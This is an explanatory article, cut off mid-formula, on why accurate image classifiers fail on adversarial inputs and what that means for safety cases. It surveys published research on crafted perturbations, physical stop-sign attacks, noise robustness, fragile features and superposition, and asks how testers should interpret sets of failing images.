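# Rare adversarial failures of image classifiers and the safety case for deploying them

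## What is an adversarial input, and what must a safety case show?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "golden retriever". Good classifiers make few mistakes on ordinary test pictures, and engineers want to use them in cars, aircraft, trains and hospitals. But they fail on some pictures that people find easy, including pictures that differ from a correctly labelled one by a change too small to notice. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately constructed or chosen to make a model err. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Researchers have found adversarial examples for image classifiers since 2013 and were still finding them in 2026, even for models trained to resist them. A safety case for a system that contains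 a classifier therefore cannot assume that none exist.

### Classifiers, detectors and test error

A computer stores a picture as a long list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each point. A classifier is a function $f$ that maps such a list to one of $k$ labels. The function is now usually a deep neural network, a statistical model with many millions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes this as a learning algorithm changing the model as more data come in. The trained network typically gives each label a probability, and the classifier outputs the most probable label. Much of the research uses ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes.

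A classifier gives one answer for the whole picture. A car's camera captures several signs, vehicles and people at once, so engineers use an *object detector*, which draws a box around each object and labels it. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to terminology from the US standards institute NIST, detectors are harder to fool because the attacker has to defeat the classification in many boxes of different sizes. People have fooled detectors too, but a result about a classifier can't be assumed to hold for a detector without a new experiment.

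Developers usually judge a classifier by its *test error*, the share of labelled pictures held back from training that it gets wrong. This is a fair estimate of how often the model will fail in use if the pictures it meets there come from the same source as the test pictures, but often they don't. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) points out that ImageNet's test pictures tend to be simple, clear close-ups, so the test may be too easy. Test error also counts all mistakes alike, so taking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier counts the same as taking a Persian cat for a candle. Finally, it doesn't measure how the model does on near neighbours of the test pictures, which is where the failures discovered in 2013 lie.

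### The 2013 finding

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took a picture $x$ that a network labelled correctly, picked a wrong label $l$, and searched for the smallest change $r$ that would produce it:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m.$$

$m$ is the number of values in the picture, $\|r\|_2$ is the overall size of the change, and the second condition keeps the result a valid picture. Their search was approximate, but for every network and every picture they tried, it found a wrongly labelled image that was hard to tell from the original. They altered a random selection of photographs so that AlexNet, a leading network of the time, labelled them "ostrich". The average change over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), less than two of the 256 brightness levels in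 an ordinary image file.

Random changes of that size have almost no effect on the classifier. Szegedy and colleagues tested this on pictures of handwritten digits, comparing crafted changes with random noise about sixteen times as large. The network classified 51% of the noisy images correctly, though the digits were hardly readable, and none of the crafted ones. So the direction of a change matters far more than its size, and random noise rarely points in a harmful direction.

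Images crafted against one network also caused errors in others. The group split the digit data into two halves and trained separate networks on each. When they enlarged the changes crafted against one network to a standard deviation of 0.1, a network trained on the other half misclassified the resulting images 43% of the time. Random noise of the same size caused errors 2.7% of the time. Because adversarial images can cause errors across networks, a property called *transfer*, an attacker may not need access to the model under attack.

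Vassilev and colleagues note that Battista Biggio's group found a similar method independently in 2013, and that attacks on simple spam filters go back to 2004. Surprisingly, networks with excellent test scores had the same weakness. Szegedy and colleagues conjectured that a network can have both because the failing images are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet so densely scattered that one lies near virtually every test picture. They said they did not know how often such images occur.

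### The error set and two kinds of robustness

A few definitions make the conjecture precise. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) write $E$ for the *error set*, all the inputs a classifier gets wrong, and $d(x,E)$ for the distance from a picture $x$ to its nearest error, then define two quantities.

*Adversarial robustness* is the share of ordinary inputs that have no error within a stated distance $\epsilon$:

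$$\mathbb{P}_{x\sim p}\,[\,d(x,E)>\epsilon\,],$$

where $p$ is the distribution of natural images from which the training data came. *Corruption robustness* is the share of randomly degraded inputs (noise, blur, fog) that the model classifies correctly:

$$\mathbb{P}_{x\sim q}\,[\,x\notin E\,],$$

where $q$ is the distribution of degraded images. Both assume that the change leaves the true label alone, so that a noisy cat is still a cat.

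In a drawing on paper, a dot represents a clean photograph, and a circle with a radius of two centimetres around it represents noisy versions of the photograph. A vertical line runs one centimetre to the right of the dot, and everything beyond it is the error region $E$. The nearest error is one centimetre from the dot, so the photograph counts as robust if $\epsilon$ is half a centimetre but not if it is one and a half. A third of the circle lies in $E$, so random noise causes an error one time in three.

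If we replace the shading with a thin needle that points at the dot, stops a millimetre short of it and crosses the circle over a single degree, random noise causes an error only once in 360 tries, but the nearest error is ten times closer. Both a tester who samples noise and an attacker would prefer this second classifier. Much of the argument over why these failures exist is about which of the two drawings real error sets resemble.

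The definitions depend on how one measures distance. Two common measures are $\ell_2$, the straight-line distance, and $\ell_\infty$, the largest change to any single number in the picture. Neither matches human eyesight well. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) observe in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel looks subtle to a person but is usually a large change by any such measure.

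*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tabulates results for four high-performing ImageNet classifiers trained on attacked images. The strongest labelled 79.7% of 1,000 test pictures correctly. When an automated attack could alter each pixel value by up to 4/255 of its range, accuracy fell to 62.3%. For about one picture in six, then, the model labelled the original correctly but got an altered version within that limit wrong. The attack can miss errors, so the true robustness may be lower.

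### Four kinds of failing input

People use "adversarial" for several sorts of picture that have little in common beyond the wrong label, and they call for different evidence.

**Small crafted perturbations** are the kind reported in 2013. They can cause errors even when an attacker can't feed numbers directly into the system. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed crafted images on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone under normal indoor light, and gave the photographs to the classifier. A large fraction of the images still got the wrong label, although the researchers had done nothing to help the perturbations survive printing and photographing.

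**Visible physical alterations** are changes to an object that people can see. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, in a pattern meant to pass for graffiti. They tested the sign on their own road-sign classifier, which had 91% test accuracy. The classifier gave the label they had chosen in 100% of the laboratory images, taken from a range of distances and angles, and in 84.8% of the video frames captured from a moving car. They had full knowledge of the model, which classified cropped pictures of signs and was much simpler than a car's whole vision system.

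**Natural images** can make a classifier fail without any tampering. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 7,500 such images, called ImageNet-A. They downloaded photographs of 200 familiar classes, discarded every one that a standard network labeled correctly, and picked clear pictures by hand from the rest. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs, had 8,925 left after the automatic filter, and kept 80. One network not used for filtering scored about 2% on ImageNet-A, while ordinary classifiers score 90% or more on the usual pictures of the same classes. The group estimated human accuracy at about 90%. Frames of one swimming alligator were classified as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

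The 2% establishes that many such pictures exist and that different models fail on the same ones. It doesn't estimate how often they turn up, because the selection removed easy pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues call them natural adversarial examples. The name is fair in that somebody chose the pictures for their difficulty, but a model that misclassifies the same photograph in normal use is making an ordinary error.

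**Images outside the intended domain** may have no correct label among the classifier's classes. CSET's example is a cat-and-dog classifier that is shown a fish. The most a designer can ask for in such a case is low confidence or a separate alarm. Hendrycks and colleagues built a second set, ImageNet-O, from 2,000 pictures of things that are not among the classifier's classes but that a standard network labelled with high confidence. Using a network's confidence to tell these pictures from ordinary ones worked barely better than guessing. A familiar object can also fall outside the domain, such as a road sign under snow when the designers planned only for dry roads. Where to set the domain's boundary is a product decision, and safety engineers have terms for describing it.

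### From wrong labels to risk

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for drafters of international standards, defines a *hazard* as a potential source of harm and *risk* as the combination of the harm's probability and severity. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after all safety measures are in place. According to the guide, every product has some residual risk, and safety means freedom from risk that is not tolerable. The risk from a wrong label therefore depends on how the label is used. Mislabelling a stop sign does no harm in a program that sorts holiday photographs, but may kill someone in a car that relies on the label to brake.

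The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as roads, weather and speeds. The *operational profile* is the probability distribution of the inputs the system will meet in use. A design domain may include snow without specifying how often it snows, but the failure rate depends on that frequency. If a sign classifier gets 1% of signs wrong in clear weather and 20% in snow, its overall error rate is about 1.2% in a city where one sign in a hundred appears in snow, and 6.7% in a city where three in ten do. The error set $E$ is the same in both cities. If $\pi$ is the operational profile, the failure rate is $\mathbb{P}_{x\sim\pi}[x\in E]$, which equals the test error only if $\pi$ matches the distribution the test pictures came from.

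A safety case is an argument that must state where the system will operate, which hazards its errors could cause there, what the rest of the system does about them, and why the residual risk is tolerable. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, give a method for the machine-learning part, and *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to a pedestrian emergency-braking system. The first global rules for driverless vehicles, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026, centre on a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

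### Chance and attack

A car can make mistakes about stop signs without anyone intending it. Gilmer and colleagues mention signs that blow over in the wind, junctions where the sign is missing, and pedestrians who wear shirts with road signs printed on them. The classifier will also mislabel some intact signs. A manufacturer can estimate how often each of these happens by driving enough miles and counting, then report the rates with error bars in the safety case. If roads and weather stay much the same, next year's rates will be close to this year's.

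An attacker chooses inputs that cause failures rather than sampling from the operational profile. Someone who wants cars to run a particular stop sign might put stickers on it in a computed pattern, cover it with a bag or, as Gilmer and colleagues suggest, knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. How often this happens depends on who has a motive, what they know and how much effort it takes, and any of these can change within a week. Gilmer and colleagues also point out that if the attacker builds inputs around the defender's model, the defender has no fixed distribution of attacks to study. The failures can also share a cause. In Eykholt's experiment, the same stickers made many frames of the sign fail together, and every passing car with that classifier would have had the same problem. An error that occurs once in a million inputs under the operational profile can therefore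 be almost certain at a junction where someone has altered the sign.

For attacks, the safety case needs a *threat model*, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and an argument that the system copes with such an attacker. The safety case must also cover ordinary errors, which research on attacks does not address; Vassilev and colleagues expressly leave ordinary inaccuracy out of their scope. Yet an attack and an accident may produce the same image. A stop sign lying in the grass looks the same whether a gale or a vandal knocked it down, and a car has to handle the junction safely in both cases, although past records can predict only the rate of gales.

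## Why do accurate classifiers fail on inputs close to ones they get right?

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues guessed that failing images lie in rare pockets scattered through the space of possible pictures. Researchers have since proposed more specific causes, four of which have substantial experimental support. Tiny changes to thousands of pixel values may add up to a large change in the output. In a space with thousands of dimensions, an error may lie close to almost any picture even when errors are rare. Networks may rely on patterns that are useful but fragile. They may also store more concepts than they have room for, so that the concepts interfere with each other. Nobody has shown that any one of these causes explains all the failures, and they lead to different advice for testers.

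### Small changes that add up

The simplest classifier, a linear one, multiplies each number in the picture by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and chooses a label according to whether the total is above or below zero. An attacker who may change each number by at most $\epsilon$ can raise the total the most by adding $\epsilon$ to every number with a positive weight and subtracting $\epsilon$ from every number with a negative one. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) pointed out that the total then rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is how many numbers the picture contains and $m$ is the average size of a weight. The effect therefore grows with $n$ even though the limit on each change stays the same.

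A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Suppose a linear classifier gives each value a weight of size 0.1 and labels a picture "cat" if its score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Changing each value by 0.01, less than three of the 256 brightness levels, can add 0.01 × 0.1 × 3,072 = 3.07 to the score if every change is in the direction that raises it. A picture that scored −2 now scores 1.07, and its label changes from "dog" to "cat". Changes of the same size in random directions mostly cancel, and typically move the score by only 0.06. The crafted change is therefore 55 times as effective. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the factor is 388.

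Deep networks are not linear, but engineers build them from parts that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. If that makes them vulnerable, a very crude attack should work. Goodfellow and colleagues computed how the network's loss $J$ (the measure of error that training reduces) changes with each value of the picture $x$ with true label $y$, and took one step in the harmful direction:

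$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,y)).$$

The fast gradient sign method changes each pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the classifier's loss. On handwritten digits, with $\epsilon=0.25$, one deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People can still read the digits despite this seemingly large change, because the originals are almost pure black and white. A purely linear model trained to distinguish 3s from 7s went from 1.6% error to 99%, so the weakness doesn't require a deep network.

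There is evidence against the strict version of this explanation. Many networks consist of linear pieces that meet at creases, and the strict version assumes that a picture and its attacked copy lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) checked this directly, found many creases between the two, more than in random directions, and concluded that the assumption is false. That conclusion is right about the strict version, but counting creases doesn't measure how sharply the function bends at each one. A score can climb steadily across a hundred pieces if their slopes are similar, and the success of a one-step attack suggests that this often happens.

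The explanation is a reason for testers to prefer attacks that follow the gradient, and to repeat them when a product gets a higher-resolution camera. With more pixels, an attacker can add up more small changes.

### Errors in noise and the nearest error

The same linear model links two things that a tester can measure, the error rate in random noise and the distance to the nearest error. Its errors fill everything on the far side of a flat boundary. Suppose a picture sits at distance $d$ from that boundary, and a tester adds Gaussian noise, which shifts each of the $n$ values by an independent random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part is a normal random number with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many values the picture has, and the label becomes wrong when it exceeds $d$. The error rate in noise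 is therefore

$$\mu = \mathbb{P}(\sigma Z > d) = \Phi(-d/\sigma), \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable and $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that it falls below $t$.

Ford and colleagues apply this to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 3,072 values each. If noise with $\sigma=0.1$ causes errors 1% of the time, then $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)=-2.33$ and the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original image. A typical noisy image is about 24 times as far away, at $\sigma\sqrt{n}=5.54$, because the shifts to all 3,072 values contribute to its distance. If images had only three values, a typical noisy image would be about 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error.

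A flat boundary can produce an error very close to a picture but few errors when noise is added to it, without a needle-shaped error region. In 3,072 dimensions, a flat boundary 0.23 from the centre of a sphere of radius 5.54 cuts off 1% of the sphere. Drawings on paper are misleading here because a line at the same distance from the centre of a circle of that radius cuts off 49% of the circle.

Ford and colleagues then checked real networks. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy versions got a wrong label. They then searched for the nearest error with *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which repeats the gradient step many times and keeps the result within a set distance of the original. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they tested ordinary networks and networks trained on noisy images. On CIFAR-10, they also tested a network trained on attacked images. For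 most test pictures, the distance to the nearest error they found was close to the linear prediction. The network trained on attacked images differed most from the prediction, with errors further away than the formula gives.

The formula only roughly estimates the distance to an error, so it doesn't establish a safe distance. In one ImageNet example, noise with $\sigma=0.08$ caused a classifier to label a panda a "miniature poodle" once in a thousand tries. The formula puts the nearest poodle error at 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong label found an image labeled "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. A tester who relied on the poodle estimate would have overstated the panda's margin tenfold. Ford and colleagues also report that one digit classifier was an exception to the formula. Training it on attacked images made it more resistant to small crafted changes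 but no better in noise, and its boundary was not close to flat.

The *Gaussian isoperimetric inequality* doesn't assume that the error boundary is flat, but it applies to the noisy pictures and not to the clean one. If noise around a picture causes errors with probability $\mu$ below one half, then at least half of the noisy pictures lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error, whatever the shape of the error set. Just as a circle has the shortest perimeter for a given area, a flat boundary is the smallest that can enclose a given probability. Errors arranged in needles or scattered bubbles with the same total probability would leave the typical noisy picture closer to an error. With 1% errors at $\sigma=0.1$, half the noisy pictures must have an error within 0.23. To raise that distance to 0.5, developers would have to cut the error rate in noise to about three in ten million.

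All five networks that Ford and colleagues measured were close to this limit. Their error regions therefore have nearly the best possible shape, but the networks make too many mistakes on noisy images for the nearest errors to be far away. Those mistakes are hard to reduce. A CIFAR-10 network trained on images with noise of $\sigma=0.15$ classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

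### Twenty million samples without an error

A classifier's errors on random inputs can be far too rare to measure, yet an attacker can still find them. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built a task simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on. They trained a network on 50 million points. It made no errors on 20 million random test points, and they estimated its error rate to be below one in 10 million.

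They then attacked it with PGD, keeping each point on its own sphere so the true label could not change. Every altered point was as probable as any other point on that sphere. The attack still found errors, on average 0.18 from a random starting point on the inner sphere, whereas the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The adversarial examples in this task were therefore ordinary points from the data distribution, contrary to some researchers' suggestion that such examples are always unnatural inputs.

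A simpler network in the same study shows how this happens. It adds up the squares of a point's coordinates along 500 perpendicular directions, each with its own weight, and assigns the point to the inner sphere if the total is below 1. It classifies every point correctly if every weight lies between 0.59 (which is $1/1.3^2$) and 1. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million random samples, although 325 of its 500 weights were outside that range. A random point's length is spread over all the directions, so weights that are too high offset weights that are too low. An attacker moves the point towards directions with out-of-range weights, where the errors no longer cancel.

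Training this network on 50 million points made all 500 weights correct and left no adversarial examples, so high dimension alone does not make them inevitable. But ordinary training optimizes average performance, which hardly depends on the worst case. When training continued from a perfect set of weights, the average loss fell, but after 1,000 steps an attack could find errors again.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved that if a classifier gets a fraction $\mu$ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)/\sqrt{n}$. In 500 dimensions ($n = 500$), this limit is 0.10 at an error rate of 1% and 0.23 at one in 10 million, so making errors 100,000 times rarer little more than doubles the limit. Photographs do not lie on spheres, so the limit doesn't transfer directly to them. Still, the experiment clearly shows that a classifier can be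 vulnerable to an attacker even when there is excellent evidence that it rarely fails by chance.

### Why large random noise can miss the weakness

Noise tests are cheap, and it would be convenient if a classifier that survived heavy noise also survived attack. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, proved that it need not. They consider a picture at distance $\epsilon$ from a flat boundary and draw noise evenly from a ball of radius $\delta$ around it. The probability that one sample crosses the boundary is at most

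$$\tfrac12\left(1-\frac{\epsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

With 3,072 values and random noise five times as large as the smallest successful attack, the chance of an error is at most about $3\times10^{-28}$. At ten times the size, it is at most about one in ten million. This is consistent with Ford and colleagues' formula, which requires noise about 24 times as large as the distance to the boundary to cause errors 1% of the time. Noise ten times the size of an attack can make a picture look very bad to a person and still almost never point closely enough toward the boundary to cause an error.

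Sutton and colleagues tested networks that told apart pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as aeroplanes and cats. A gradient attack succeeded on about 90% of test images. They then applied 2,000 random changes to each vulnerable image, each up to a stated multiple of the attack's size, and counted the images that were misclassified at least once.

| Images | Vulnerable to attack | Exposed by noise up to 5 times the attack | Exposed by noise up to 10 times the attack |
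|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pairs | 90.0% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| German traffic signs, pairs | 77.0% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | not computed | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.1% | not computed | 1.4% |

ImageNet pictures have about 50 times as many values as CIFAR-10 pictures, and noise exposes weaknesses in far fewer of them, as the theory predicts. But the CIFAR-10 rate of 40.6% is much higher than a flat boundary would produce. If the boundary were flat, each try would have a one in ten million chance of causing an error, so 2,000 tries would expose about one picture in 5,000. One plausible reason for the higher measured rate is that the attack did not find the nearest error. A flat boundary at about 60% of the distance to the error it found would give roughly the measured rate.

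Training on random noise is inefficient for the same reason. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit-recognition network on images with random changes as large at each pixel as those in their attack, and it still misclassified 86.2% of attacked images. Training on attacked images reduced this to 17.9%. Ford and colleagues got a moderate improvement from much larger noise, but Sutton and colleagues found that training with large noise reduced accuracy a lot and helped little against attacks.

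Passing a noise test is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will withstand an attack, unless the noise was many times larger than the attack. Sutton and colleagues extend this warning to methods that certify a safe radius around an image by sampling noise, which they argue may need an impractical number of samples. Failing a noise test is still informative, and these tests do catch some bad defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that other researchers had already broken, and found that none of them improved performance in noise.

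### Patterns that are useful but fragile

Geometry explains how near the errors are, but not why a particular change makes a network label a dog as a cat. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that the change adds something meaningful. As Elimadi (2026) summarises the idea in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, networks rely partly on "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label on clean pictures but do not survive small changes. Training only for accuracy does not discourage a network from using these patterns. An attacker can then replace the faint signs of a dog with those of a cat without changing the parts of the picture that people look at.

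The main evidence is a relabelling experiment. An experimenter takes a training photograph of, for example, a dog, uses an existing network to compute a small change that makes that network answer "cat", and labels the altered picture "cat". The other photographs get the same treatment, each with its own wrong label. To a person, the results look like ordinary pictures with the wrong labels. A new network is then trained on these pictures alone and tested on unaltered photographs with their proper labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) reports that this training induces correct behaviour on clean pictures, although one would expect the new network to call dogs cats.

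The visible content of the altered pictures would have taught the new network the wrong labels, so it must have learned from the small changes. Those changes must carry patterns that real cats also have, which is hard to reconcile with the view that they exploit meaningless quirks of one network. The experiment doesn't show that every adversarial change carries such patterns. It also doesn't settle whether the fragility comes from the patterns themselves or from the way the first network stored them. Gorton and Lewis prefer the second explanation, in which an attack triggers a mixture of useful circuits that interfere with one another.

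Fragile patterns would explain why attacks transfer between networks. Szegedy and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on separate halves of the data, but the same faint patterns were presumably present in both halves. Fragile patterns would also explain why training on attacked images tends to lower accuracy on clean ones, since the network stops using some useful information. If this is right, two classifiers trained on similar pictures are poor backups for each other. A tester should try images crafted against one on the other.

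### Concepts that share dimensions

Inside a network, each layer turns the picture into a new list of numbers. Researchers often model a concept, or *feature*, such as "fur" or "wheel", as a direction in the space of those lists. A layer of 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. If the network represents more features than that, some directions must overlap, an arrangement known as *superposition*. Reading off one feature then picks up a little of the others. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1, the reading for feature $j$ is

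$$a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

Interference is the total that other features add to the reading for "cat". It normally stays small because most features are absent from any one picture. Suppose 100 other features each overlap with "cat" by 0.05. If three of them are present at full strength, they add 0.15, which the network can learn to ignore. An attacker who raises all 100 by just 0.2 adds 1.0, as much as a real cat would. The arithmetic is the same as Goodfellow's, with features in place of pixels.

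Nelson Elhage and colleagues suggested a link between adversarial vulnerability and superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), they found that the vulnerability of small networks increased with the number of features per dimension, but they hesitated to say how much this mattered in practice. Gorton and Lewis later trained toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. When the features were rarer, the networks represented more of them and became more vulnerable, except for a dip in vulnerability where features sat in opposite pairs. Training on attacked inputs reduced superposition.

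Gorton and Lewis had no way to set the amount of superposition in ResNet18, a full-sized image classifier, so they could test only whether more robust versions of it have less superposition. They measured this indirectly with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few features at a time. Its reconstructions were more accurate for the more robust versions, which suggests that they have less superposition. Images altered by PGD attacks also activated 2.8 times as many features in the last stage as clean images did. Both results are consistent with superposition causing some of the vulnerability, but Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that the results can't show how much.

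Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used the overlaps between features in a small synthetic network to predict the best attack. The attacks that PGD found pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random directions gave 0. When the network had a dimension for every class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. How often attacks transferred between networks also depended on the overlaps. When strong correlations in the data forced networks to arrange their features alike, 98% of attacks transferred, compared with 5% when the features were independent.

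Results on photographs are more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. When that layer used two numbers to represent ten classes, the overlaps predicted how an attack would shift the scores of the other classes, with a correlation of 0.89. When it used ten numbers, the correlation fell to 0.16. But the two-number network labelled only 58.7% of clean pictures correctly, against 89.3% for the wider one, so the theory works best on a network too inaccurate to deploy. A heavy training penalty on large weights had a similar effect without a narrow layer. The group concludes that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

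Elimadi connects superposition with fragile features. In toy networks like those of Gorton and Lewis, Elimadi made 30 features strong and 70 weak, and training on attacked inputs caused the network to drop exactly the 70 weak ones. With fewer features to store, the network overlaps them less. The set-up nearly guarantees this result, though, because the strong features were 30 times as strong as the weak ones, and an attack of the permitted size was several times larger than a weak feature at full strength. It is an open question whether the patterns in photographs divide so neatly into strong and weak.

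### The case against superposition

Many researchers came to believe in superposition because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026 Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, an older image classifier, with ordinary improvements to its architecture. The share of neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%, with no change in size or training data. Smaller versions used broader concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, rather than packing unrelated ones together. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata calls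 all this a working hypothesis.

Evidence from Anthropic supports the same conclusion. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron in a language model added two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

Even if real image classifiers are this tidy, their features may still interfere with each other, though toy networks that force 100 features into 20 units may be a poor guide to them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), distinguishes whether neurons are tidy from whether feature directions overlap, since neurons can respond to several features even when no directions overlap. Some overlap is unavoidable in ResNet-18, which computes 1,000 ImageNet class scores from 512 numbers, because 1,000 directions cannot all be at right angles in 512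 dimensions, however clear the meaning of each neuron. Interference may also occur in the connections between features. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes connections between features that never occur together in ordinary data.

A 1% rate among sampled cases also doesn't rule out an attack, because an attacker can search for the rare cases, as with errors in noise. The findings about neurons weaken the claim that superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, but they don't test whether an attacker can exploit the remaining overlap.

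### Which explanations can be true together

Most of these explanations can be true together. The explanation that small changes add up is nearly the same as the one based on the geometry of noise, since the formula for the distance to the nearest error comes from a linear model. Fragile patterns would explain which directions are dangerous, and superposition would explain how a network comes to mix them up. Stevinson and colleagues also treat their mechanism as an addition to the earlier ones.

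The main disagreement is over where the fragility comes from. If it comes from faint patterns in the photographs, any accurate network trained on those photographs will tend to learn them. Stevinson and colleagues argue instead that the same feature can be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with those that decide the label. On their view, giving a network more room to represent features should make it less fragile even if the data stay the same. A clean test would vary superposition alone in a full-sized classifier, but Gorton and Lewis had no method for doing that. Meanwhile, a tester can use the overlap theory to decide which attacks to try first. The final layer's weights show which classes overlap most, so it is sensible to start by trying to make the classifier confuse those classes.

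The geometric account has the most direct support on real networks. Ford and colleagues found that robustness to attack improves together with robustness to noise and blur, as the account might suggest, but not with robustness to some other image conditions. On CIFAR-10 pictures with the most severe loss of contrast, an ordinary network scored 85.7% and one trained on attacked images scored 55.3%. Training on attacked images and training on noise also each reduced accuracy on foggy pictures. An ImageNet network trained on noise classified 57% of very noisy pictures correctly, but only 10% after the same pictures were saved as JPEG files, a change that people can hardly see.

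## When does a set of failing images show a robustness problem?

If small changes to most images can cause errors, a determined tester will nearly always find some, so finding them is not enough to show a problem in use. The conclusions an engineer can draw from a set of failing images depend first on how the tester collected them, and then on what the images have in common.

### Sampled failures and found failures

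Suppose a manufacturer draws 10,000 images at random from everything its cameras record in use, has people label them, and finds 50 that the classifier got wrong. The estimated failure rate is 0.5%, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.005\times0.995/10{,}000}$, or 0.07 percentage points. An exact calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.37% to 0.66%. This assumes the images are independent. If all 50 failures were consecutive video frames of one faded sign, the manufacturer has in effect seen one failure, and knows much less about the rate than the interval implies.

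Suppose a team searches a million candidate images and finds 50 failures. Dividing gives 0.005%, but that isn't the classifier's failure rate in use. The candidates may be much harder or easier than the images it is used on. The team may also have stopped at 50 because it had enough, or thrown out failures that looked alike. The 50 images do show that such failures exist and that a search of this size can find them. They also refute any claim that the classifier never fails on pictures of this kind, though one image would be enough for that.

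ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult natural photographs, includes 80 photographs of dragonflies, but that number depends on how long graduate students spent selecting them. After running an automatic filter, Hendrycks and colleagues cut the dragonfly photographs to 1,452 by allowing each particular confusion to appear at most 15 times. They then picked the final 80, and say they could have picked hundreds more with more time. The filter kept 11% of the photographs, but this isn't an error rate, because the filter removed every photograph that its networks classified correctly in any of ten crops.

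Selecting images that one model gets wrong also distorts comparisons between models. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) tested 103 public classifiers on a sample of ImageNet-A. ResNet-50, the type of network used to filter the images, came last, below even AlexNet from 2012. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that one version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, got wrong in all 324 zoomed crops. That version of CLIP came last of the 103 classifiers on ImageNet-Hard.

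Safety engineers deliberately collect images that a classifier gets wrong. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) define a good test set as one that exercises the system with problematic inputs, and they expect measured performance to fall when engineers add such inputs. A lower score on the enlarged test set then means that the search found failures, not that the classifier has become worse.

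A search can still lead to a rate if random sampling follows it. Suppose the failures suggest that snow-covered signs are a problem. Engineers can then estimate how often such signs occur in use and how often the classifier fails on a random sample of them. If $R$ is the set of images with snow-covered signs and $\pi$ is the operational profile, the failures with this cause have the rate

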